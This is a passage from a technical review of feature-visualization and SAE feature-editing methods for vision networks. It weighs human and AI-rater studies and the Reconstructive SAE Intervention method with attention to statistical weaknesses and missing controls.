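Görgün and colleagues also ran the occlusion task with 42 people, using four class outputs and nine inner neurons of ResNet50.

| Method | Correct, class outputs | Correct, inner neurons |
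|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| Fourier | 90.48% | 87.30% |

This study tests prediction, including for inner neurons, but the differences are small. If the methods shared the trials equally, the percentages correspond to 42 answers per method for the class outputs and 126 for the inner neurons. VITAL's lead over MACO would then be three answers for the class outputs and eight for the inner neurons. The study also had no group without visualizations, and in the MACO pilot such a group reached 83%.

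Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models rate pictures of 100 SAE features from a convolutional network. For each feature and method, the raters saw four unlabeled pictures, described what the pictures had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The mean human score was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for the MACO baseline, which may not be the published method, and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The individual scores vary a lot, and the means calculated from them differ slightly from these.

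| Rater | MACO baseline | EnergyDPS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 2.90 | 0.13 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 2.31 | 0.34 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 3.57 | 2.55 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 2.73 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.90 | 0.81 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |

All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, so the direction of the result is fairly reliable. The size of the preference is unreliable because the third person accounts for about three quarters of the gap among the human raters. The other three people rated EnergyDPS only 0.30 higher on average.

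A clear shared concept may also come from the generator, and the ratings can't show when it does. The raters didn't see top examples for comparison, and nobody had to predict an activation.

### Editing one feature of a real photograph

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use synthesis to add to real photographs instead of replacing them. They start from the problem that top examples can't separate properties that usually occur together. In one case, a feature's top photographs all show birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could also concern the tail's pose or whether the bird is flying.

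Their method, Reconstructive SAE Intervention, changes one SAE feature in a photograph's patch tokens and turns the result back into an image:

1. Run the photograph through a large ViT, either DINOv3 or SigLIP2, up to the second-to-last layer.
2. Find the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches.
3. Change each of these tokens from h to h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw, where z is the feature's activation and w is its direction in the SAE's decoder.
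4. Run the tokens through the last block.
5. Use a pretrained image decoder to turn the final patch tokens into an image.

A γ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. If z is 5, removing the feature subtracts 5w from the token and doubling it adds 5w. The method keeps the rest of the original token, so the SAE's reconstruction errors don't affect the image.

For the bird feature, increasing the activation turned the tail bright white, which suggests that the feature responds to white tail feathers. The method doesn't search for an image by optimization, so it avoids the noise that optimization can add.

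CLS features need an extra step because the image decoder accepts only patch tokens. Gu and colleagues compute the gradient of the CLS feature with respect to the patch tokens, pick the patch features that are both active and influential, and move the tokens along a combination of those features' directions.

At one strength, following the raw gradient raised the CLS feature by 342.5 inside the network. But when the researchers decoded the image and ran it through the network again, the feature was 18.5 lower than in the unedited reconstruction. With a combination of 256 patch features, the increase was 99.8 inside the network and 33.9 after decoding. The raw gradient evidently finds changes that raise the feature but that the decoder can't turn into a corresponding picture.

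### What the edited images add to photographs

To test the explanations, Gu and colleagues drew 1,000 patch features for each combination of network and dataset and chose five pairs of held-out photographs for each feature. The photographs in each pair were similar overall, but the feature was at least six times as active in one as in the other. An AI evaluator, GPT-5.6 Terra, used the evidence about the feature to try to pick the photograph with the higher activation, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

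The table shows the results for DINOv3 on two datasets of birds (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
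| All three | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

On the bird and car datasets, adding low-activation photographs to the top examples improves accuracy three to six times as much as adding reconstructions. These photographs are easy to find, so they should be the first addition to any set of top examples. Adding reconstructions as well raises accuracy by another one or two percentage points. With 5,000 pairs per setting, each accuracy has a standard error of at least about 0.6 points, so a single gain of this size is weak evidence of a benefit. But adding reconstructions to both kinds of photographs improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, so they probably do help slightly.

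A heatmap of the feature's activation may explain part of the final gain. Gu and colleagues write that the top examples came with this heatmap, but it appears in their printed instructions only for all three together, not for top and low-activation examples alone. The heatmap may therefore have been missing in the latter case.

On ImageNet, adding reconstructions to the top examples lowers accuracy for DINOv3 from 74.7% to 71.4%. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's coarser categories make the task easier. This could explain why reconstructions don't help, but not why they lower accuracy. The dataset can't be the whole reason, because the same addition slightly raises accuracy for SigLIP2, from 71.8% to 72.3%. A more likely explanation is that some reconstructions are misleading.

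The researchers ran the edited images through the network again to check whether each feature had moved in the intended direction. Patch features had done so in only 64.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for random changes, while CLS features had done so in 87.0%. A viewer therefore can't assume that a visible change in an edited image is what activates the patch feature. Keeping only the edits that pass this check would be a simple improvement.

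The image decoder is also a strong parametric prior. Comparing two reconstructions of the same photograph removes much of its influence, because anything the decoder adds to both, such as a certain kind of background, cancels out. But the prior can still affect the difference between them. If birds with white tails usually have white wing bars too, the decoder may draw both when only the tail feature increases. Editing an unrelated feature and checking whether the evaluator's accuracy still rises would be a useful control, but the accuracy test didn't include it.

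The benefit of reconstructions also depends on the form of the explanation. In a smaller test with 200 NABirds features, the evaluator had to summarize the evidence in one sentence and predict from that sentence alone. Adding reconstructions to both kinds of photographs made no difference (67.3% without them, 67.1% with them). When the evaluator could look at the images directly, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.9%. Two common automatic scores for such sentences, agreement with CLIP and overlap with the active region, hardly changed with the type of evidence.

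No people took part in these tests, and an AI model may find small differences between images easier or harder to use than a person would. The studies of MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS also didn't test whether the pictures help someone who already has top examples. A study could test this for inner units of a large ViT by giving one group of participants top and low-activation photographs, a second group the same photographs plus visualizations of the unit, and a third group the photographs plus visualizations of an unrelated unit. The second group's lead over the third would show how much the visualizations add.
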